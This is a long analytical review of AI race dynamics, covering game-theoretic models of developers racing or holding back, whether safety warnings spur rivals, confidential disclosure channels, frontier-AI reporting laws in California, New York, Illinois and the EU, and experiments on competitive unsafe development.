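Companies can also end up racing for a prize that they expect to harm them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When more firms share the same resources, less goes to safety and more to speed. Reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for a firm below a critical market size, but above that size firms race even though the expected payoff is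 negative.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a safe win is worth 10 to a firm, and a disaster is worth −10 to every firm, whoever causes it. If the risk of disaster is 40%, winning is worth 2 on average. If extra competitors push the risk up to 60%, winning is worth −2, but letting another firm win is worth −6. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate". As in Tan's model, the conclusion assumes that a firm can't escape the disaster by staying out.

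However, racing isn't a dominant strategy in this model. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Incentives drive the race, but they depend partly on what each firm believes about the others.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that rivals can also respond to one developer's slowdown by speeding up. In this model, one developer wins a commercial prize, and every developer keeps a business of its own unless there is a catastrophe. When one developer slows down, its rivals are more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But with three or more developers, an extra month's lead also improves the rivals' odds by more than it did before. Starting from equal speeds, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is worth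 more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each developer's own business, where *N* is the number of developers. With two developers this condition always holds, but with three the prize must be worth more than three times the business, and with five, more than 15 times. In an industry with many developers, news that one was holding back could therefore encourage the others to speed up.

The number of developers has a large effect on speed in Gan's main example. Two developers each spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, three spend 50%, and four spend 95%, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan chose the reward for arriving early so that three developers would spend 50%, in line with a published scenario. The figures therefore illustrate how incentives might grow with competition but don't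 measure their present strength.

### When restraint pays whatever the rival does

Edward Roussel and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that states could choose to pause out of self-interest alone. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is between 0 and 1 and measures the winner's advantage. A disaster is worth −*C* to both. Each state either races or pauses to maximise safety. A state that pauses can still win but is less likely to. The chance of disaster is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

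Who wins also depends on the gap in capability between the states and on the amount of technological uncertainty, σ. In the formula for the odds, σ has the opposite effect to decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. When σ is low, the leading state is likely to win even if its lead is small.

Unlike in the RAND model, only the winner's care affects the danger. A state that pauses while its rival races might still win, and its AI would then be safe, so pausing alone reduces the danger. If *C* is high enough, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

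The table shows results from Roussel and colleagues' formulas for a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with σ = 0.1. When *C* is 2, a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
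| 73% | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Two evenly matched states face a coordination game over a wide range of costs. With σ at 0.2, they can both pause once the cost *C* is above 0.8, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 2.2. More uncertainty favours restraint. A moderate lead narrows the range and a large lead eliminates it, because the leader is willing to pause alone while the laggard still sees a chance to overtake.

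Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a pause is limited but growing, because people increasingly recognise the danger. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatories, opinion polls and a series of government actions. This evidence is rather weak. Public opinion may differ from the views of the people who decide how fast to develop AI, and President Trump rescinded one of the government actions, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, soon after returning to office.

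### Which game are developers in?

The four views differ on the value of θ. News can tip the leading developers from mutual restraint to mutual racing only if their θ is between 0 and 1, which corresponds to the middle range of hazards in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

Ikaxas's essay shows how much depends on the estimated risk of disaster and the estimated value of winning. In its model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. Nothing happens if neither builds it. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −1, and if both build, each has an equal chance of winning. The winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*, which means a loss of *k* for both sides.

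If the rival builds, building is always better. If the rival stops, a side that builds can expect 1 − *q* − *qk*. When this is positive, which means the risk *q* is below 1/(1 + *k*), building is still better and the sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is negative, stopping is better and they are in a coordination game.

These payoffs also determine how much trust restraint requires, since θ is (1 − *q*)/(*qk*). At the dividing line θ is 1, so restraint requires certainty. The last column below gives the risk at which θ falls to 1/2, the cutoff for developers that can only assume a rival is as likely to race as to hold back.

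| Cost of disaster compared with value of winning | Building is dominant if the risk is below | Sides still need better-than-even trust if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 67% |
| 9 times as large | 10% | 18% |
| 99 times as large | 1% | 2% |

Ash claimed that deterrence would work only if the risk of disaster was well above 50%. In this model, that is true only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. Ikaxas considers it conservative to assume that a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, because it could mean human extinction, and notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. By this reasoning, they should be willing to stop if they were sure that everyone else would.

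One reader of the essay replied that winning could be worth far more to the decision-makers than Ikaxas allows. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. The reader also thought losing might not be so bad, since the winner would probably share most of the loser's values. A milder loss wouldn't move the line between the two games, but it would reduce the trust needed for restraint in the coordination game.

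Ikaxas compares building superintelligence with not building it at all. Restraint is less drastic, since developers keep building but more slowly, and its appeal depends on how much danger it removes. Suppose a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing carries a 15% risk of disaster, and a lone racer is sure to win. If restraint removed the risk entirely, joint restraint would be worth 0 and racing alone −0.5, so the developers would be in a coordination game. If restraint only reduced the risk to 10%, joint restraint would be worth −0.9 and racing alone still −0.5, so they would be in a prisoner's dilemma even though racing was no more or less dangerous. A developer can therefore be very worried about AI and still find racing dominant if it doubts that slowing down would help much.

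Most of these models are also about countries. A country might fear that coming second means losing its independence, whereas a company that comes second often stays in business, so its race is less desperate. But a company may count only its own losses from a disaster, as Fudenberg and Koh assume.

Nobody seems to have measured developers' payoffs well enough to settle the matter. Katja Grace, who has long disputed the arms-race description, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good even for selfish reasons, and the estimates above give her some support. It is hard to be confident that racing is dominant for everyone. But tipping requires each leading developer to believe that joint restraint would remove much of the danger, which takes more than general alarm about AI. Every one of them must believe this because a single developer for which racing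 is dominant can lead the rest to race.

### What rivals already know

Another argument for this view doesn't depend on the payoffs. Developers may already know so much about each other through staff, suppliers and customers that they learn little from public announcements.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes several ways developers' knowledge reaches their rivals. Developers publish papers, hire one another's researchers and sell access to their models, which rivals can then study. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, so they could train their own models on the answers.

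This is good evidence that rivals can copy a model once it is available, but much weaker evidence that they know about models only their developer can use. There seems to be little published evidence on what developers learn about each other from shared suppliers or customers, though a chip maker or a large business client could plausibly know a lot about several developers.

One of Arbel and Tokson's own examples suggests that announcements convey something new. Researchers had long speculated that a model would become more capable if it did more computation before answering. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which worked this way, but revealed little about how it had built the model. According to Arbel and Tokson, the release showed competitors that the approach worked at scale, and they redirected their efforts towards it. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The timing doesn't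 prove that o1 led to R1, since DeepSeek may already have been working on something similar. But even a rival that knows an idea and employs people who understand it can learn a great deal from seeing it succeed.

Leaks also undermine the claim that racing is dominant. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, being first is worth less. In Tan's example, when the follower's share rises from nothing to 40%, the value at which a side wants to deploy first rises from 2 to 10, so an AGI worth 8 would no longer provoke a race to deploy. Someone who thinks news adds nothing because everything leaks should therefore be slower to conclude that developers have to race. The main exception would be AI that improves itself so quickly that a short lead keeps growing. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, expecting diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up.

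### How news can change the payoffs

News can also affect developers by changing how they see the prize or the danger, without determining which of two equilibria they reach. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess these the same way, and expect cooperation to become possible if both come to see the danger as greater than the advantage of being first. In the RAND example, a convincing warning could raise the perceived cost of racing from 1 to 3. This would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, although the countries might keep racing because they distrust each other. A further rise to 5 would reduce θ to 0.4, low enough for restraint even if each side thought the other equally likely to race or hold back.

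News of capability can have equally large effects. In Roussel and colleagues' model, suppose two states believe they are evenly matched and that a disaster would be twice as bad as winning is good. They could settle on either racing or pausing. If a benchmark then showed that one of them had a 73% chance of winning, the only equilibrium would be for both to race. If it showed an 88% chance, the leader would pause and the laggard would race. The news changes the equilibria because each state's choice depends on how likely it thinks it is to win.

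A disclosure can also reveal a competitor that nobody had taken seriously. In Gan's example, two developers that discovered a third developer as capable as themselves would increase the share of their computing power devoted to capability research from 11% to 50%. This is not tipping, since the situations with two and three developers each have their own equilibrium, but an outsider would see an announcement followed by a much faster race.

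If racing or restraint is a dominant strategy, such news should affect a developer equally whether it is private or public, because the developer's choice doesn't depend on who else has heard it. In a coordination game, making the news public can add to its effect, as in the global-games model. Comparing how developers respond to private and public news would therefore be a better test of which game they are in than observing that they speed up after an announcement.

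## The view that it depends on who is told: warnings, regulators and rivals

On the fourth view, the effect of a warning depends on whether it reaches defenders, such as software companies that can fix the flaws an AI model has found, or rivals, who may take it as a sign of progress and speed up. Haotian Ding, of Renmin University of China, models this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, in which a developer decides whether to publish a warning, knowing that a rival will read it. Ding chose the numbers in the worked example to show how the model behaves, not to estimate real risks.

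### What a warning tells a rival

Developer A tests a model and may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A also knows whether its research is advanced, which here means A has passed a milestone but a rival could still catch up. In Ding's example, 20% of tests reveal a danger. A developer that finds one has a 70% chance of having advanced research, compared with 10% for one that doesn't.

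If developer A has found a danger, it can publish a warning or stay silent. If it hasn't, it has no evidence to publish, so a warning proves that the danger is real. The warning contains nothing about how advanced A is. Defenders respond to it by taking precautions. Developer B, the rival, either keeps to its schedule or engages in pursuit, meaning it brings its research forward.

B loses 3 by pursuing, and another 3 if the danger is real, because rushing is then more likely to cause an accident that hurts B too. B gains 10 from pursuit if A is advanced, and nothing if it isn't. If *m* is the probability that A is advanced, B's expected payoff from pursuit after a warning is 10*m* − 6, so B pursues only if *m* is at least 0.6. This threshold, *u* in Ding's notation, is the loss from pursuit, 6, divided by the gain from catching up with an advanced developer, 10.

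Without any news, B thinks there is a 22% chance that A is advanced and expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up, so it keeps to its schedule. A warning gives B a reason to slow down, because the danger is real, but also a reason to speed up, because A is probably advanced. If developers had to publish every danger they found, *m* would be 0.7 after a warning and B would always pursue.

### Why advanced developers warn less often

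Warnings in the model are voluntary, and A doesn't always gain by issuing one. Its return is the reduction in its own accident risk plus any outside reward, such as good publicity or a subsidy. The reporting cost, which covers work such as checking the evidence and removing details that would help attackers, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If B pursues, A also loses 3 if A is advanced and 1 otherwise, because an advanced developer has a more valuable lead to lose.

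Suppose the return is 4. If B never pursued, every developer with a reporting cost below 4 would warn, advanced or not. *m* would then be 0.7, and B would want to pursue. If B always pursued, advanced developers would warn only if their cost was below 1, and others only if theirs was below 3. Advanced developers would publish 8% of their dangerous findings and others 25%. *m* would then be 0.44, and B would no longer want to pursue.

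In equilibrium, B pursues after 60.61% of warnings. This makes *m* exactly 0.6, so B is indifferent between pursuing and not. Advanced developers publish 18% of their dangerous findings and others publish 28%. A developer with a reporting cost of 3 would withhold a finding if the developer was advanced, but would otherwise publish it. B believes every warning, but it knows that advanced developers are more likely to keep quiet, so it infers less progress from a voluntary warning than from a compulsory one.

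This can happen even if B doesn't choose at random. Ding also considers a rival that doesn't disclose its cost of speeding up. A rival with plenty of spare computing power might pursue when one with little wouldn't, and A can't tell which kind it faces.

If the return is 1 or less, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns. Each developer stays silent because it expects that B would take any warning as proof that the sender is advanced, and would then pursue. Ding argues that B shouldn't think this, because less advanced developers have more to gain by warning. But as long as everyone stayed silent, nothing would correct B's mistake.

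### Rewards for warning

In the example, the chance of an accident that harms the whole industry is 3.6% if nobody warns. After a warning, defenders' precautions reduce that chance by 3 percentage points, but pursuit, if it happens, raises it by 4. A warning therefore reduces the risk on average if the chance of pursuit is below 75%.

| Outside reward | A's total return | Dangerous findings published | Chance of pursuit after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
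|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 4% | 11% | −0.0202 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 13% | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 21% | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 38% | 100% | +0.0767 |

With no outside reward, A gains from a warning only because an accident becomes less likely. A would lose 25 in an accident, so reducing its probability by 3 points is worth 0.75. A also bears the reporting cost and the risk of pursuit, so it will issue a warning only if the precautions reduce the chance of an accident by more than pursuit is expected to increase it. Everyone is exposed to the same accident, so unrewarded warnings reduce the overall risk in the model even though some of them provoke pursuit.

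Large rewards can undo this, because a developer that gets enough publicity from a warning will issue it even if the likely pursuit makes an accident more probable. A small reward still helps. Without a reward, A warns too rarely because it ignores the harm that an accident would do to others. The best reward in the example is 1.725, and with a reward above 4.2, warnings do more harm than good. By Ding's formula, a developer that would itself lose 140 or more in an accident should get no reward, since it already has enough reason to warn.

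A developer's warning about a capability can increase overall risk even if the developer isn't rewarded for giving it. This can happen when the warning mainly protects the developer's own users, while rivals pursuing the capability endanger people whose losses the developer doesn't bear.

Outsiders could easily miss the effect of a larger reward. In each of the first three rows of the table, 60% of warnings come from advanced developers. A larger reward persuades more of them to warn, but more frequent pursuit deters enough of them to keep the share at 60%. Someone who checked only that warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of developers would not notice the chance of pursuit rising from 11% to 61%.

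### Telling defenders in confidence

Now suppose A can also send defenders a confidential report that B never sees. The report reaches fewer defenders, so it reduces the risk by 2 points instead of 3. If A's return from a public warning is 4, its return from a confidential report is 3.75. In Ding's example, adding this option cuts the chance of pursuit after a public warning from 60.61% to 8.33% and increases the reduction in accident risk from 0.0244 to 0.1593 points.

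An advanced developer gains 0.25 by going public instead of reporting in confidence, but loses 3 if B pursues. If B pursued after more than 8.33% of public warnings (0.25 divided by 3), every advanced developer would report in confidence. Only less advanced developers would then warn publicly, so B would have no reason to pursue. If B pursued less often than that, no advanced developer would report in confidence, and B would infer so much progress from public warnings that it would always pursue. B must therefore pursue after 8.33% of public warnings. About a third of the advanced developers that report do so in confidence, and all the less advanced ones go public.

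Ding's formulas also give results for other rewards and for a confidential channel on its own. The table shows the change in accident risk in percentage points.

| Channels available | No outside reward | Reward of 3.25 | Reward of 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public only | −0.0202 | −0.0244 | +0.0767 |
| Confidential only | −0.0167 | −0.1250 | −0.2250 |
| Both | −0.0239 | −0.1593 | −0.2843 |

Without a reward, public warnings alone work slightly better than confidential reports alone, because they reach more defenders and rarely lead to pursuit. With a reward, confidential reports work much better. Having both is best in every column. If A gets the same reward for either kind of report, a larger reward doesn't change the 0.25 that an advanced developer gains by going public, so it doesn't lead to more pursuit. (With both channels there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns publicly,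 and the results are then those for confidential reports only.)

### Several rivals, leaks and benchmark scores

Ding's model has only one rival. Adding more would make little difference if each decided independently and each pursuit did separate harm. With two rivals and a return of 4, each would pursue after about 30% of warnings, so there would still be an average of 0.61 pursuits per warning.

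But rivals may also respond to each other. Suppose a rival that keeps to its schedule loses an extra 2 if the other rival pursues. Its threshold is then 0.6 if it is sure the other will keep to its schedule, and 0.4 if it is sure the other will pursue. If a public warning left both rivals thinking A had a 50% chance of being advanced, they could both keep to their schedules or both pursue, depending on what each expected of the other. Ding's model has no tipping of this kind, because B's choice depends only on what it believes about A. With several rivals, a public warning could do more harm than the model suggests, because each rival would know that the others had seen it.

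Confidential reports could leak. When both channels are in use, only advanced developers report confidentially, so a leaked report would reveal more about A's progress than a public warning does, and B would certainly pursue. If each confidential report had a 10% chance of leaking, advanced developers would have less reason to make one. The chance of pursuit after a public warning would then rise from 8.3% to 18.3%, and the reduction in accident risk would shrink from 0.159 to about 0.127 points. If the chance of a leak were above about 52%, advanced developers would stop reporting confidentially.

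Ding also assumes that warnings contain no direct information about capability. Real warnings often contain some, as when Anthropic published benchmark results with its warning about Claude Mythos Preview. In the model, if every warning revealed exactly how advanced A was, B would pursue every advanced developer that warned and leave the others alone. At a return of 4, advanced developers would publish only 8% of their dangerous findings, but the others would publish 33% because they could warn without provoking anyone. The accident risk would fall by 0.048 points, about twice as much as when warnings contain no information about progress.

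That result probably makes benchmark scores look better than they are. In the model, all dangers are equally serious, but the most advanced developers presumably find the worst ones, so their silence would matter more. It is also easier to prove that an AI system is advanced than that it isn't, because a developer can always hold back its best results.

Finally, B can still catch up with an advanced A in this model. If A's lead were too large for that, news of A's progress would discourage B, and advanced developers would have more reason to warn than others.

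### Coordinated disclosure

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues drew on interviews with 66 experts to design a confidential US channel for reporting dual-use AI capabilities. These capabilities could do serious harm, such as by helping people build biological weapons, but may also be useful for defence. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw in a program often tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

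The developer or outside tester who discovers the capability reports it to a coordinator, ideally in the federal government. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to defenders, such as government agencies, cybersecurity companies and firms that make DNA to order. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that an office with 15 staff and an annual budget of $8 million could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year. In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers during training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Government agencies work with the developer to find and fix those flaws. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

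Companies had several reasons not to report such discoveries. They worried that poor security outside the company could expose their trade secrets or damage their reputations. Reporting could also create legal trouble, for instance if a model had worked out classified information, and companies were unsure whether antitrust law allowed them to share test results with each other. Outside researchers with no trusted way to report a discovery might publish too early and alert people who would misuse the capability.

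To reassure developers, O'Brien and colleagues recommended exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and leaving a model's architecture, training data and training methods out of reports. This would make it harder for a rival to copy the AI model. But in Ding's model, B pursues because it infers that A is advanced, which it can do without knowing A's methods. The proposed reports would include full results of dangerous-capability tests and the amount of computing power used in training, and a rival could learn far more from these than from a bare warning.

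The proposal also counts other AI companies among the defenders, partly because they may need to check their own models for the same danger. This is sensible for safety, but some reports could then reach the companies that a confidential channel is supposed to keep from pursuing the same capability. O'Brien and colleagues note that the coordinator need not share some details. It could tell rivals what to look for without naming the developer that found it, though there are so few leading developers that rivals might guess.

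### What developers must publish and what only authorities see

Several laws now require developers to publish some safety information and send other information to an authority in confidence. The main one in California is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, covers the same kinds of companies as the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and put most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

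The European Union's AI Act has special rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety rules are in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models in August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

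| Law | What large developers publish | What goes only to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results when they release a model | Summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months; critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California | The same summaries; incidents, within 72 hours |
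| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as in California, plus a redacted report from an independent audit (framework and audits from 2028) | The same summaries; incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework and model reports; serious incidents |

A safety framework under the state laws explains how a developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what the developer does to prevent one. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from what they publish, but must generally describe what they removed and why.

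In California, the confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict internal-use summaries to staff who need to see them. The state exempts these summaries and incident reports from its public-records law. Starting in 2027, the office will send the legislature and governor an annual report on incidents containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can share them with other government bodies. The office can also consider requiring developers to publish more, including information about past incidents. In Illinois, the reports go to the state's emergency management agency. The independent auditor can see unredacted documents, but the state normally receives the same redacted audit report as the public.

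In the EU, the confidential documents go to the Commission's AI Office. Developers that follow the code also report serious incidents to national authorities, as Baker Botts' *EU Releases General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes.

### How well the laws fit the problem

The state laws give rivals little early news of progress. A developer doesn't have to publish its risk assessments until it releases a model, and by then rivals can test the model themselves. Information about models it uses internally stays with the authorities. This roughly matches the policy Ding's results support, provided the reports don't leak.

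Ding's formulas also suggest that confidentiality matters more when reporting is compulsory. If developers had to publish every dangerous finding, B would always pursue, and the accident risk in the example would rise by 0.2 points. If they had to report every such finding in confidence instead, the risk would fall by 0.4 points, even if the reports reached only the smaller group of defenders. Either rule might make developers less eager to look for dangers, since Ding notes that compulsory disclosure can change which tests companies choose to run.

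However, in the model, a confidential report reduces risk only because defenders act on it. The state laws' provisions for sharing reports mention only government bodies, not the software companies or DNA manufacturers that would have to take many of the precautions. An agency that received a worrying report would still need a way to pass the relevant part to those companies. O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator would have passed it on.

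The laws also don't require developers to report a dangerous capability as soon as they discover it. A critical safety incident generally involves actual harm, although it also includes a model deceiving its developer in ways that substantially increase the risk of catastrophe. Discovering that an unreleased model can find serious software flaws isn't in itself an incident. If the developer was using the model internally, the authorities might not learn of the discovery until the next quarterly summary.

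The state laws make public warnings somewhat more credible by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. A penalty that size would do little to deter a developer that expected to gain much more by misleading its rivals.

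The main argument for openness was that it can reassure rivals that a developer is holding back, and confidential reports can't do that. Illinois's audits may help a little, because rivals will learn from them whether a developer has substantially complied with the law and its own safety framework. But the framework is about managing catastrophic risk and needn't limit how fast the developer increases its models' capabilities, so a developer could pass every audit without holding back.

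## Does news of a rival's progress spur or deter? Evidence from experiments

In Ding's model of safety warnings, news of a developer's progress spurs a rival that can still catch up, but would discourage one with no hope of doing so. Economists have studied these effects for decades in patent races, where firms compete to make a discovery first. Experimenters have begun to test them with people, language models and role-playing teams.

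### Leads that discourage and leads that invite a chase

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed that even a tiny lead can make a rival give up if each firm always sees exactly how far the other has got and the follower has no way to jump ahead. The follower stays in the race if it can leapfrog the leader, for instance by making progress before the leader finds out.

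In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek (2021) modelled two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. More effort brings a breakthrough sooner on average, but a firm's costs rise with the square of its effort. When firms can see each other's progress, the effect of a rival's first breakthrough on a firm's effort depends on whether that firm has also made one. The table gives each firm's effort according to Kocourek's equations when firms barely discount the future. Only the ratios between the numbers matter.

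| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm has no breakthrough** | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| **Firm has one** | 0.38 | 0.67 |

When a rival makes a breakthrough, a firm that hasn't made one reduces its effort by 30%, while a firm that has increases its effort by 76%. The two firms' combined effort falls by 12% when one pulls ahead, then more than doubles when the other catches up. If AI developers behave like this, the same announcement could lead one developer to speed up and another to slow down, and an outsider would need to know what each had already built to predict their reactions.

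Firms also react to silence. When progress is secret in Kocourek's model, a firm becomes increasingly convinced that its rival has made a breakthrough. A firm without a breakthrough of its own gradually slows down, while a firm that has one gradually speeds up. An announcement therefore affects a firm only to the extent that it differs from what the firm had already assumed.

AI development, unlike a patent race, has no agreed finishing line. Kocourek contrasts these results with Hörner's model of a race that never ends, in which the leading firm earns more for as long as it stays ahead, and competition isn't necessarily fiercest when the firms are close. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), a leader's extra effort can also lower or raise the return on the follower's effort, depending on factors such as patent protection, reverse engineering and the spread of knowledge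 between firms. Since AI developers can copy so much from one another, a leader's progress probably makes a follower's research more productive, which would make the follower more likely to give chase.

Firms may also choose their announcements for the effect on rivals. Ding describes a 2026 model by Shao, Wu and Zhang in which a milestone shows both that something is feasible and that the firm that reached it has a wider lead. Firms in the model disclose a milestone when doing so deters rivals more than it encourages them. If AI developers did the same, their announcements would deter rivals more often than leaks would.

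### Laboratory tests of the cutoff model

The global-games model predicts a cutoff at which players switch from one action to the other. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) tested this prediction. Participants chose repeatedly between a safe option with a fixed payment and a risky one that paid only if enough others chose it too. In some sessions everyone knew the payoffs exactly, and in others each person saw only a noisy private estimate of them.

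People mostly used cutoffs, and the cutoffs moved in the predicted direction when the payoffs changed. But whether information about the payoffs was common knowledge or private made only a small difference. When everyone knew the payoffs, groups took the risky option more readily than the global-games cutoff implies, which brought them closer to the equilibrium that was best for everyone. Their behaviour was also about as predictable as with private information, although in theory common knowledge allows several equilibria.

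Restraint is the risky option for developers, so the result suggests that shared knowledge of the stakes makes joint restraint slightly more likely without making developers' behaviour much more erratic.

Szkup and Trevino (2020) found a larger departure from theory in *Sentiments, Strategic Uncertainty, and Information Structures in Coordination Games*. In theory, very precise private signals should lead players to the risk-dominant equilibrium, but participants came close to the equilibrium that was best for everyone. When asked what they expected others to do, people with precise signals were too optimistic about others' willingness to take the risky action, and people with vague signals were too pessimistic. In this report's first payoff table, where the theory predicts a race, players like these would often have held back, but poor information would have made them more likely to race.

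People also seem to react less to publicity than the theory implies. In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2014), Cornand and Heinemann used Morris and Shin's game, in which players want their choices to fit both the actual conditions and the other players' choices. Participants gave the public signal less weight than they would have in equilibrium, as if they were thinking only a step or two ahead about what others would do.

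Suppose, for example, that the public and private signals are equally precise and that players put a weight of 3/4 on matching each other. Players who ignored each other would give the public signal a weight of 0.5. A player who expected the others to do that would give it 0.69, and one who reasoned a step further would give it 0.76. In equilibrium the weight is 0.8.

Limited reasoning also makes public news less harmful. In the earlier example of a vague public signal, overreaction raised the average squared error from 1 to 1.33. If everyone reasoned only one step ahead, the error would be 0.94, so the news would help. With two steps it would be 1.03, so the news would do slight harm. AI company executives may reason further ahead than the experimental participants, who were mostly students, but to overreact as much as in the example, they would also have to believe that their rivals reason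 further ahead.

### A race between paid participants

These experiments gave people information about payoffs, not about a rival's progress. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han let participants see each other's progress as they raced. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and 340 completed the experiment.

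The two players in each pair acted as companies developing a technology. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one, so it averaged about nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units of experimental currency, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

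Choosing Unsafe also earned 1.4 more units per round, whatever the other player did. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. After every round, each player saw both players' moves, earnings, risk and progress.

The table compares the results with the predictions of a model in which players copy strategies that earn more. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports these predictions, which assume that players respond strongly to differences in earnings.

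| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round | Predicted Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 2% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Under the coin-toss rule from the global-games section, companies that choose one approach for the whole race should choose Unsafe below a maximum risk of about 66% and Safe above it. The participants showed no such switch. This is only mild evidence against the cutoff model, because they knew the risk exactly and could change course in any round.

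People chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10%. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The difference isn't statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

### The rival's last move and the gap between players

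A rival's last move better predicted what people did next. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, which is equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to about 70%. Unsafe paid the same extra amount in each round whatever the rival did, so the round payments gave players no reason to copy each other. Players who copied a rival's Unsafe move may have been protecting their chance of the prize or retaliating.

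The size of this effect depends on the statistical method. For players whose own last move was Safe, the main analysis implies that a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about 90%. The method Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows for some pairs being generally less safe than others. It gives an increase of only 33%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

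Falling behind had a less consistent effect than the experiment's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. But this result is barely significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis ignores players' first moves. The estimates also suggest that players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. This could be because people who like to choose Unsafe tend to get ahead.

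Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Each player's moves depend on everything both players have done before. A stronger test would have a computer choose some of the rival's moves at random.

Still, people responded more consistently to a rival's last move, which signals effort and bears on trust, than to the gap between the players, which signals capability. The response to conduct also works in both directions, since players who saw a Safe move were more likely to choose Safe themselves. This favours the view that openness can support joint restraint, at least when each side can see what the other is doing as well as how far it has got.

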